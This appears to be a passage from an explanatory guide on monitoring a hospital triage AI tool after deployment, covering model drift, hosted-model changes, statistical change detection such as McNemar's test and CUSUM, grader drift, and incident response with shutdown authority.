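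Suppose that in June the hospital tool gives 2,000 patients a probability of about 80%, 1,500 about 50% and the other 36,500 about 1%. It flags the first two groups. At baseline, 70%, 40% and 0.67% of patients with these scores were urgent. The formula predicts 1,400 + 600 = 2,000 urgent patients detected and about 243 missed, a sensitivity of 89%.

The estimate is accurate only if those baseline percentages still hold. If the new stroke treatment and a change in how nurses write notes doubled the share of urgent patients among those not flagged, the tool would miss 486 urgent patients and its sensitivity would be about 80%. The estimate would still be 89%, because nothing in the formula would have changed. The method therefore fails when the tool starts making new kinds of errors with high confidence, which is also when the hospital most needs a warning.

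A second method reweights the old graded cases to match the new mix of patients. In the interpreter example, it would correctly predict 85.8%. The method assumes that the tool does as well as before on each kind of case, which concept drift and system changes both make untrue. It also can't cover kinds of cases missing from the baseline, such as patients with a new virus, because there are no old results to reweight.

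Other methods compare two models or train another model to predict errors. If two models disagree on 20% of yes-or-no answers, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. But a rise in disagreement doesn't prove that either model has got worse, because one may have stopped making a mistake that both used to make. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since both models can make the same mistake. Badea and colleagues trained a model to predict the size of each X-ray classifier's errors, and it explained only 6% and 8% of the variation. They describe their version as too weak to be a fair test of the approach. They also point out that any such estimate fails if a shift changes the errors without changing the signal used to estimate them.

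These estimates are most useful to the hospital group between measurements. If the estimate falls sharply, the group should grade a new sample early. It should never record a label-free estimate in the baseline as if doctors had graded the cases.

### Hosted models that change without notice

Many AI products rely on a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers and is available to customers through an interface. The provider can change the model or the software around it without telling anyone. According to Rao and colleagues, practitioners at NIST's workshops complained that they can't see into these models directly and that vendors release new versions faster than practitioners can check them.

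*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made this a public issue, but it now mainly shows how hard such changes are to measure. The study compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's success at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, figures that VentureBeat's *Not just in your head* repeated. OpenAI offered both models as dated snapshots, so the study did not uncover a secret change.

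A critical essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. It added 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". It concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers of their own and still found that accuracy fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The type of number probably explains much of the disagreement. The critics excluded numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew from all non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, half or more of which are even and easy to rule out. Telling the March version to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow the instruction and typically gave a one-word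 answer.

The test of computer code had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. The critics objected that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%. The model had become better at programming but more often failed to follow the instruction to return only code.

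The essay distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour and argues that only the behaviour had clearly changed. That was a fair correction to claims that GPT-4 was losing its abilities. But a change in behaviour still matters to an operator, because software that expects plain code will fail on the new format however good the code is. The hospital group should score the format and content of its test outputs separately. It should also count changed answers, because the accuracy figure can hide them. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

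Outputs can also get worse while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the systems that serve its Claude models. The first sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes discarded the most probable next word, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

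Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where errors had occurred.

A hospital's fixed test set could easily have missed the first fault as well. At 0.8%, it would affect about four of 500 test cases. If half of those four came out wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.4 points, which is too little to notice. A user whose request went to the wrong server was also likely to be sent there again, so in a test run in a single session, the fault might have affected nearly every case or none. Running the cases in small batches, at different hours and in new sessions, gives a more representative result. How the hospital accesses the model also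 matters, since misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service.

Changes to the software around the model caused another decline in the spring of 2026, this time in Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. On 26 March a fault appeared in how the software stored earlier work. On 16 April the company added an instruction to write less, which made the code worse, and removed it four days later. Anthropic says that staff use and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The developer interface was not affected, so an evaluator who tested only that interface would have missed the decline.

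### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

Running a full test set every hour would be expensive, and researchers have developed much cheaper checks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, which is a word or part of a word. Some providers also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These vary a little from request to request even when nothing has changed, because they depend on the hardware and on what other users are asking at the same moment. The test therefore compares averages over many requests:

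$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens. In the laboratory, the test could detect one extra training step, but it was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of retraining that alters the model very little. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

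Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per model every 14 months. All but three involved models whose weights anyone can download, which users might have expected to be more stable. They found none in OpenAI's 19 models. They could not confirm the changes. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the models available to them through one large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs.

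A later method by some of the same researchers needs only the model's ordinary output. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. If the model's internal score for one token is higher by $\delta$, and $T$ is the temperature (the setting for randomness), the model chooses that token with probability

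$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, a change in $\delta$ from 0 to 0.02 raises this probability from 50% to 88%. At a temperature of 1, it would rise only to 50.5%. A tiny change in the model can therefore visibly shift the output at low temperature if two tokens are nearly tied, whereas a token that is far ahead is still chosen every time. To find near-ties, the researchers send random prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services they tested. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also use only the output.

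In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) use a fixed set of prompts instead. They collect 800 very short answers, convert them to embeddings and compare them with the baseline using a statistic closely related to the kernel test. In trials on their own server, they changed the model family, the version, the serving software and the numerical precision. The next hourly check detected each of these changes. A small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

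The researchers also followed one model, Kimi K2, on several companies' servers. In November 2025 it was completely stable on the servers of its developer, Moonshot, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's version raised an alarm. In December an alarm at a third company, Parasail, coincided with a move to different hardware after a machine failed. Parasail confirmed this, so the alarm is one of the few with a known cause. Most of the researchers work for Project VAIL, which runs the monitor.

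None of these tests measures accuracy. Parasail's new hardware may have made no difference to anyone's work, and a change that matters for triage notes could be hard to detect in replies to the letter "x". The tests also query the model directly, so they would miss a change to the vendor's prompt, the retrieved documents or the software that shortens long notes. The hospital group may not be able to query the model directly, because its notes pass through the vendor's product. It could ask the vendor to run one of these tests every hour and report any alarms, and then run its own fixed test set through the normal interface after each alarm.

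## Repeating the measurement and testing for change

The hospital group needs two schedules, because its fixed test set and its live sample detect different changes and take very different amounts of time to grade. The fixed test set has stored answers, so software can score the tool's flags on all 500 cases in minutes, whereas doctors need about 200 hours to grade a new live sample.

### How often to measure

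| | Fixed test set | Live sample |
|---|---|---|
| When | Every week, and after every known change to the model, prompt, retrieved documents or software | Every three months |
| What it can detect | Changes in the system | Changes in performance on current patients, whatever the cause |
| What it misses | New kinds of patients, new correct answers | Faults that start and end between samples |
| Smallest fall it usually detects | About 2 points in accuracy | About 7 points in sensitivity, with 400 urgent visits each time |

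Suppose a fault lowers the tool's sensitivity from 88% to 80%, so that it misses 160 more urgent patients a month. If the group samples every three months and grading takes another month, the fault will last two and a half months on average before the results arrive. By then the tool will have missed about 400 more patients. Monthly samples would reduce this to about 240 but triple the doctors' work.

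The best interval between measurements depends on the volume of cases, the severity of errors and the speed of change. A clinic with 20 urgent patients a month would miss only one or two more because of the same fault, but it would need 20 months to collect 400 urgent visits, so it might do better to review every urgent patient. A yearly sample may be enough for a tool that drafts appointment reminders, but not for triage, where errors are more serious. A hosted model that the vendor updates every fortnight needs testing more often than one that the hospital runs unchanged on its own servers.

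No accepted formula combines these factors. Rao and colleagues list as open questions how often to repeat the measurement and whether a fixed schedule or particular events should trigger it. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, sources on traditional machine learning favour scheduled monitoring, while those on generative AI report more real-time monitoring. The reviewers treat neither as more advanced and say the choice depends on how soon evidence arrives, how serious a failure would be, what monitoring costs and how much human judgement it needs.

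Testing only after announced changes is not enough. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an AI agent that keeps memories is not the same system a week later, even if nobody has announced a change. They propose stating in advance when test evidence expires. The hospital group could, for example, let a live result expire after four months or when the vendor replaces the model, whichever comes first.

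### Comparing two runs of the same cases

Suppose the vendor updates the tool, and its accuracy on the fixed test set falls from 88% to 84.4%, or 3.6 points.

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 410 | 30 | 440 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 422 | 78 | 500 |

If the group treated the two runs as separate samples, it would compare 440 out of 500 with 422 out of 500 and find no significant difference (*p* is about 0.10). McNemar's test instead uses only the 42 cases whose result changed. If the update made no difference, a changed case would be as likely to improve as to get worse, so the group would expect about 21 in each direction. With $b$ cases that got worse and $c$ that improved, the test statistic is

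$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} \approx 7.7$$

which gives a *p*-value of about 0.006. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about 1.1 to 6.1 points. When fewer than 25 cases change, it is safer to calculate the probability exactly, as if tossing a coin for each changed case. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, follows this rule. Here the exact *p*-value is 0.008.

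Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of language models and found that an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many cases as McNemar's test.

A small *p*-value from two single runs doesn't prove that the update caused the fall. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much another run would differ. Many verdicts can change between runs even when the total hardly moves. In a retest reported in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items the first time and 8 the second, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts were the same.

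The hospital group therefore needs to know how many changes are normal. Two runs of the unchanged tool usually differ on about six cases, so 42 is far more than normal. If they usually differed on 40, only the imbalance between 30 and 12 would be suspicious. The imbalance can also mislead, because the test assumes that cases change independently. A faulty server could make many cases go wrong together in one run, and the next day's run might be fine.

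Running the test five times before the update and five times after it, at different hours, would resolve most of this uncertainty. If the old version gets between 438 and 442 cases right and the new one between 420 and 424, ordinary variation is very unlikely to explain the drop. If the old version's scores range from 420 to 445, the drop could be due to chance.

The repeated runs also allow a more sensitive comparison of individual cases. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies McNemar's test to whether an agent solves each task consistently, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the number of successes on each task. The Wilcoxon test can register a drop from three successes in five runs to one, which McNemar's test does not count because the agent did not solve the task consistently before or after.

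McNemar's statistic would be zero if 20 cases got worse and 20 improved, so the group should also report the total number of changed cases.

### Why frequent tests cause false alarms

Testing every month creates the same problem as comparing many demographic groups. Over twelve independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

and over 52 weekly tests it is 93%. Staff who investigate several false alarms a year may start to ignore real ones.

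The hospital group compares every month with the same baseline, so its tests are not fully independent. This makes the chance of at least one false alarm somewhat lower than 46%, but the false alarms tend to cluster. If the tool scored above its usual level by chance in the baseline run, every later month will tend to look worse, which is another reason to run the baseline several times.

With a Bonferroni correction, the threshold for each monthly test would be about 0.4%, and the 3.6-point fall, with a *p*-value of 0.6%, would no longer be significant. The correction works only if the group fixes the number of tests in advance. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any ordinary test repeated without end will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model never changes.

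In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation, which the paper calls the industry default. This practice raised false alarms in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed, and in 67% on a second dataset.

### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories have used control charts to deal with the same problem for about a century. A control chart plots a measurement over time around its usual value and flags a point only when it falls outside wide limits, usually three standard errors from that value.

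The hospital group already collects a suitable weekly measurement, the share of flags that doctors reject, because a doctor reviews every flagged patient. At baseline, doctors rejected 45% of roughly 740 flags a week. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, which puts the limits at 39.5% and 50.5%. If staffing or infections make the weekly share vary more than this, the group should calculate the limits from the variation observed between normal weeks.

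This chart can detect a sudden fault quickly, but it is slow to detect a small, lasting change. If the share of rejected flags rose from 45% to 47%, it would take 35 weeks on average for a weekly result to exceed the upper limit of 50.5%.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, detects small changes sooner by adding them up:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's value and $\mu_0$ is the baseline value. The slack, $k$, is a small excess that the group ignores each week, usually half the change it wants to detect. The sum starts at zero and never goes below it, so a run of good weeks can't hide a later problem. The group raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. In this example the baseline is 45%, the slack is one point and the limit is eight points.

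| Week | Flags rejected | Excess over 46% | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 47% | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 45% | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 48% | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 47% | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 49% | +3 | 6 |
| 7 | 47% | +1 | 7 |
| 8 | 48% | +2 | 9 (alarm) |

No single week came near the control chart's upper limit, but the sum exceeded eight in week 8. The sum was last at zero in week 3, so the change probably began around week 4, and the group can first look at updates from around that time.

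A lower limit detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms. These averages assume independent weeks with normal random variation:

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a rise from 45% to 47% |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart, upper limit only | 740 weeks | 35 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of 5 | 110 weeks | 5 to 6 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of 8 | 700 weeks | 8 to 9 weeks |

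With a limit of eight, CUSUM raises false alarms about as rarely as the control chart but detects the small rise roughly four times as fast. The control chart detects a sudden jump of ten points slightly faster, so many operators run both.

Neither shows why the share of rejected flags has risen. The tool may have got worse, the doctors may have become stricter, or there may have been fewer urgent patients over the summer. The measurement also doesn't cover patients the tool didn't flag, so it can't replace the live sample.

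### Tests that remain valid at every look

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur on average, but it will eventually raise one if it runs long enough. Some newer tests offer a stronger guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a monitor as valid at a chosen level, such as 5%, if its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most that level, however long it runs.

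One way to build such a monitor is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The analyst starts with an imaginary pot of one unit and updates it after each flag:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left(1 + \lambda\,(x_t - 0.45)\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the doctor rejects the flag and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the analyst chooses before seeing the result. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, each rejected flag multiplies the pot by 1.055 and each accepted flag multiplies it by 0.955. If doctors still reject 45% of flags, the average multiplier is 1, so the pot doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the pot ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The group can therefore check after every patient, indefinitely, and raise an alarm if the pot reaches 20. If the share of rejected flags rose to 48% just as the bet started, the pot would typically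 reach 20 after about 1,700 flags, or a little over two weeks.

However, the size of the bet has to suit the size of the change. With the same $\lambda$, the pot would tend to shrink if the share rose only to 46%, so the test would probably never detect that rise. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen alternative can leave such a monitor unable to detect a change, and recommends averaging over a range of alternatives. For the hospital, that means splitting the pot between bets of several sizes.

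A long period without change can also delay detection of a later one. While doctors reject 45% of flags, the pot typically loses about 60% of its value each week, and after a few months it would take a long time to recover. Monitors can avoid this by restarting the bet regularly, but each restart creates another chance of a false alarm. The guarantee then limits how often false alarms occur, as CUSUM does, rather than the chance that one ever occurs.

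Recent studies have adapted these tests to deployed risk models. Farran's monitor checks whether a model's stated probabilities are still calibrated and estimates when a change began. On a benchmark with artificial drift, it detected about as many changes as the strongest alternatives but was much slower when the drift affected only part of the data. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) proposes a monitor for loan models that takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests whether the model still identifies which loans are riskier. A recession that raises every borrower's odds of default by the same factor should therefore not trigger it. A similar design could help the hospital group ignore seasonal changes in the number of urgent patients.

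The guarantees hold only if the data meet the test's assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) applied a monitor to forecasting models on five real data series, including weather, traffic and electricity use. The monitor assumes exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. Under the textbook guarantee, at most about 7 of the 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did.

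Some of those series may really have changed, since the researchers did not claim they were stable. But the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift. The forecasting system kept adjusting itself, partly in response to the monitor, which probably made its errors depend on one another, though the experiment couldn't isolate the cause. Han and Qu advise testing the installed monitor on data in which nothing has changed. The hospital group could replay its logs from a stable period and count the alarms. If there are many, it should try monitoring weekly totals instead of individual patients, because patients on the same shift are not independent.

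### Tracking gaps between groups

CUSUM can also track the gap in performance between two demographic groups, but most of the evidence so far comes from simulations. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) monitored the gap in error rates between simulated patients with commercial insurance and those with public insurance or none. It introduced a change partway through each of 48 runs and compared three alarm limits. Each monitoring period covered 1,200 patients.

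| Alarm limit | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 of 48 | 1.5 periods | 59 |
| Medium | 40 of 48 | 2.5 periods | 27 |
| High | 38 of 48 | 2.9 periods | 11 |

The averages don't show how differently the same alarm limit can perform in different populations. Of the three simulated populations, one accounted for all 27 false alarms at the medium limit and another for seven of the eight missed changes. A vendor's alarm limit from a different hospital may therefore be far too sensitive or not sensitive enough, so the hospital group should set its own using data from a stable period.

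Narla also used CUSUM on simulated changes, to monitor fairness adjustments in 21 combinations of model and dataset. The monitor allowed a gap of 10 percentage points in the share of positive predictions, plus a slack of one point, and raised an alarm when the accumulated excess passed 10 points. It flagged nine models within two steps of deployment, because the adjustment had never brought their gap below 10 points. It flagged five others seven or eight steps into the simulated change and never flagged the remaining seven. One of those seven reached a gap of about 13 points, but this added only two points per step to the accumulated excess, and the simulation ended before the total passed 10.

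Small numbers would make such monitoring difficult in a real hospital. Only about 28 urgent patients with an interpreter arrive each week, so even if doctors graded all of them, the standard error of the weekly sensitivity would be nearly eight percentage points. Monthly totals would be less noisy but would delay the alarm. The hospital could monitor the share of rejected flags among patients with an interpreter each week without extra work, but it couldn't detect missed patients this way.

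### Stability in agents and free text

Repeated yes-or-no flags are easy to compare, but two summaries can give the same facts in different words. The hospital group should therefore compare which critical facts each summary includes. Suppose a note records a penicillin allergy and four of five summaries of that note mention it. The five summaries form ten pairs, and both summaries mention the allergy in six of them, so agreement on that fact is 60%. The group can average this figure over all the critical facts in the test set and report it with the omission rate.

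For an agent that completes tasks, the chance of succeeding every time may matter more than average accuracy. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* measures this as pass^k, the probability that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task on each run and the runs are independent, it has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Agents can also reach the same result in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues compare the types of action an agent takes on each run and their sequence. Suppose an agent reads the patient's record, checks a guideline and orders a test. On the next run it checks the guideline first. The types of action are identical, but two of the three positions in the sequence differ, so the sequence scores 0.33 out of 1. In their tests of 15 models, agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in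 the sequence. Swapping two searches may be harmless, but ordering a drug before checking for allergies is not. An operator should therefore list the unsafe sequences and count them separately.

Rewording the instructions also tests stability. Rabanser and colleagues gave each agent five paraphrases of every task and divided its accuracy on them by its accuracy on the original wording, capping the result at 1. Simulated technical failures, such as a tool that stopped responding, had little effect on most models, but sensitivity to paraphrases varied considerably. New failures and new successes can cancel out in this ratio, so when the hospital group tests paraphrases of its own notes, it should count the flags that change, as it does after an update.

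Some researchers also monitor the reasoning that an agent writes out before it acts, since this could change while the answers stay the same. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose comparing new reasoning with an approved baseline of at least 500 samples for the riskiest agents. In their simulation, a simple way of setting the alarm limit wrongly flagged roughly 90% of unchanged agents in the riskiest group, because the samples used to set the limit differed in size from those monitored later. Using the same procedure for both removed the false alarms. They have not tested the method on agents in use.

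If an agent's memory retains earlier test runs, later runs are no longer a fair repeat. The operator can start each run from a saved copy of the baseline memory to test for system changes, and from a copy of the current memory to measure the effect of accumulated memories.

### When the grader changes

A score can also change because the grading has changed. The provider of an automated grader may update its model, someone may edit the grading prompt, or doctors who grade may gradually become stricter.

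Li detects changes in an automated grader with a set of anchors, which are stored outputs that people have already graded. The current grader scores them again at regular intervals. The outputs and human grades stay the same even when the product changes, so if the gap between the human and automated scores changes, the grader must have changed.

Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another as the grader, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five new outputs, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 outputs, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

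Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong conclusion. When Li artificially made the grader much harsher, the smaller set of anchors registered the change so slowly that the method identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, although only the grader had changed. With the larger set, it did so in none. The two model and prompt changes in the study used real graders, but Li constructed the declines in product quality by selecting low-scoring examples, so the method still needs to be tested on a product that got worse in use.

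When the grader changes, the hospital group can regrade stored outputs to make the old and new results comparable. Suppose the old grader marked 3.4% of 10,000 statements from the first month as hallucinations, and six months later a new version marks 4.5% of 10,000 new statements. The group runs the new grader on the first month's statements and, if the old grader is still available, runs it on the new ones.

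| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Statements from the first month | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Statements six months later | 3.6% | 4.5% |

The apparent rise was 1.1 points, but the new grader marks 0.9 points more than the old one on the old statements. The remaining 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to +0.8, are not good evidence that the tool has got worse. The old grader also gives a rise of 0.2 points, which supports this. If the two graders gave rises of different sizes, the new one would probably be grading something in the new summaries differently, and subtracting 0.9 points would not be enough. Doctors would then have to grade a sample of both sets.

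Human graders need a similar check. As in the test for concept drift, the group can mix old visits (200 in this example) into each new batch without marking them. This time, it asks the doctors to apply the original rubric instead of current practice. Suppose 14 visits change from "not urgent" to "urgent" and four change the other way. Because there are only 18 changes, the group uses the exact form of McNemar's test, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. This is moderate evidence that the doctors have become more inclined to call patients urgent under the same written rule. The doctors should discuss the changed cases before grading the rest of the batch.

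If the group deliberately revises the rubric, doctors should regrade a random part of the baseline sample under the new version, using the original sampling weights. The tool's baseline sensitivity might be 87.8% under the old rubric and 84% under the new one. A later result of 84.5% under the new rubric would then show no decline, whereas comparing it with the old figure would wrongly suggest a fall of more than three points. The group should publish both baseline figures and mark the date of the revision on its charts.

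For all of this, the group needs to keep the notes, the tool's outputs, the individual grades and every version of the rubric, as far as privacy rules allow. The group also needs to renew the anchors from time to time, because if medical practice changes so much that the original human grades are no longer right, a grader that follows current practice will appear to have drifted.

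## Responding to a breach and renewing the baseline

Suppose the hospital group reruns its fixed test set, and the tool's flags differ from the baseline on 34 of the 500 cases. Two runs of the unchanged tool usually differ on about six. In 31 of the 34 cases, the tool flagged the patient at baseline but no longer does.

### From the alarm to a decision

The audit team first checks the measurement. It confirms that all 500 notes reached the tool, that no output is blank because of a timeout, and that nobody has changed the reference answers or the scoring software. A second run two hours later gives almost the same result, so random variation does not explain the breach.

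A data fault that affects real patients' notes as well as the test is as dangerous as a worse model. If it affected only the test, the team could repair the damaged file and close the alarm. Here, 29 of the 34 changed cases have notes longer than 2,000 characters, although only 60 of the 500 test notes are that long. The previous Tuesday night, the vendor updated the software that carries notes to the tool, and the software now cuts off everything after the 2,000th character. The contract required notice of changes to the model, but the vendor didn't consider this update a model change.

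The team then uses the live log to estimate the harm. About 160 patients a day have long notes. The tool used to flag 32 of them and now flags 18, while its flags on shorter notes haven't changed. If 55% of the 14 missing flags would have been correct, the usual rate for flags, the tool is missing about eight additional urgent patients a day. Its overall sensitivity would be roughly 76%, far below the group's 85% limit. This estimate is rough, but it takes minutes, while grading a new live sample would take weeks.

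| Response | When it is suitable | What it would mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | The change is small or doubtful, and a delay would do little harm | About eight more missed patients for each day of delay |
| Add human review | The affected cases are known and staff have time for them | Nurses decide on about 160 long notes a day |
| Roll back | A recent change caused the fault and the old version still exists | The vendor restores the earlier software |
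| Suspend | Nobody knows the cause or which patients it affects | Nurses decide on every patient, and doctors do about 80 more reviews a day |

The group doesn't need to be certain before it acts. Suspending the tool for a day because of a false alarm would give the doctors about 80 extra reviews, which they have the capacity to do. Before launch, the nurses found 90% of urgent patients without the tool, so suspending it should not increase the number of missed patients unless the nurses are out of practice.

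Since the team knows which notes are affected, it chooses a narrower response. Until the vendor restores the old software, nurses decide which patients with long notes wait. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose controls for withholding, downgrading or suspending an AI system's actions when the conditions that support them fail. The hospital's response is a downgrade, because the tool still sorts patients, but only those with short notes.

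Human review can protect patients less than it appears to. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a nominal reviewer is not enough if clinicians receive too many outputs, lack the time to question them or can't reliably detect the errors. The group therefore hides the tool's output on long notes, so that nurses make their own decisions instead of glancing at the tool's.

Watching suits an uncertain result better than a clearly bad one. The first baseline left it unclear whether the tool's sensitivity exceeded 85%. There was no better version to restore, so the sensible response was to grade more visits while a named person accepted the risk.

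Once the vendor has restored the old software, the group reruns the test set and finds only five flags that differ from the baseline. It then runs the tool silently on long notes for two days to check that it again raises about 32 flags a day. The group has to choose the trial's length itself because, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, no formal guidelines exist for silent trials.

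### Finding patients who were already harmed

About 960 patients with long notes came in during the six days of the fault. Restoring the software does not help them, so the group runs their complete notes through the restored tool, which flags about 84 patients that it had not flagged before. Doctors read those records first, starting with patients who have gone home, because someone with an undetected heart attack may still need treatment. About 46 of the 84 were probably urgent, though nurses may have stepped in for some of them.

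The group checks the summaries separately because a doctor may have seen a flagged patient promptly but read a summary that left out an allergy from the end of the note. It compares the old and new summaries of all 960 notes for missing allergies, medicines and abnormal vital signs.

This is possible only because the hospital kept the complete notes, not just the shortened versions the tool received. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the system version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affects care, so that others can reconstruct what happened. The review also recommends writing a rollback plan in advance, and notes that hospitals must report serious incidents to manufacturers and authorities where the rules require it.

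If nobody can tell when a fault began, the search has to go back to the last good measurement. For a fault that only the live sample can detect, that could mean checking four months of visits, because samples are three months apart and grading takes another month.

The hospital also has to tell the patients. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, proposes that hospitals decide before anything goes wrong who will investigate incidents, inform patients and provide redress. Agyei does not present this as existing law. At a minimum, a doctor should explain to each harmed patient what the tool missed and what difference the delay made.

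### Who can switch the system off

In a talk reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, who heads the medical safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who has authority over an AI tool before they introduce it. The article distinguishes between the authority to override the tool immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to decide that it is safe to use again.

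The hospital group could give the first power to every nurse and doctor, and the second to the senior emergency doctor on duty at each site. That doctor should not need permission from the vendor, the finance department or whoever bought the tool. Only the medical director or a named deputy should be able to restart the tool, after seeing the test results. Stopping should be easier than restarting, because a mistaken suspension takes up some doctors' time, whereas a patient can die if the tool is restarted by mistake.

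The authority to suspend the tool is useless if only the vendor can turn it off and the vendor's support line is closed at night. The group should practise turning the tool off on a weekend night and time how long it takes until every site has stopped using the flags. These drills also give nurses practice at making decisions without the flags.

Vought's memo M-25-21 gave US federal agencies 365 days from April 2025 to document that their high-impact AI follows the minimum risk management practices. If a particular use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The shutdown needs to be safe because a benefits agency that switched off its software with nobody ready to process claims could leave people without money. The memo also requires, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.

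There are two exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice by finding in writing, from a risk assessment of that system, that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year, and must report it to the White House budget office within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer has certified them, but they must still follow the practices where practicable.

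This duty covers only the agency's practices, so an agency could complete every test and assessment and still have a mediocre system. Poor performance falls under the memo's separate requirement for a plan to stop, and an agency that can't properly mitigate the risk must stop using the AI. Setting a tolerance limit in advance makes the duty to stop much harder to avoid.

### When to set a new baseline

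A baseline eventually stops describing the system in use. A new one is justified when the hospital deliberately adopts a new version, when the patients or the correct answers have changed permanently, or when a new rubric makes old and new grades impossible to compare. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists similar reasons to reassess a medical tool, including altered input pipelines and redesigned workflows.

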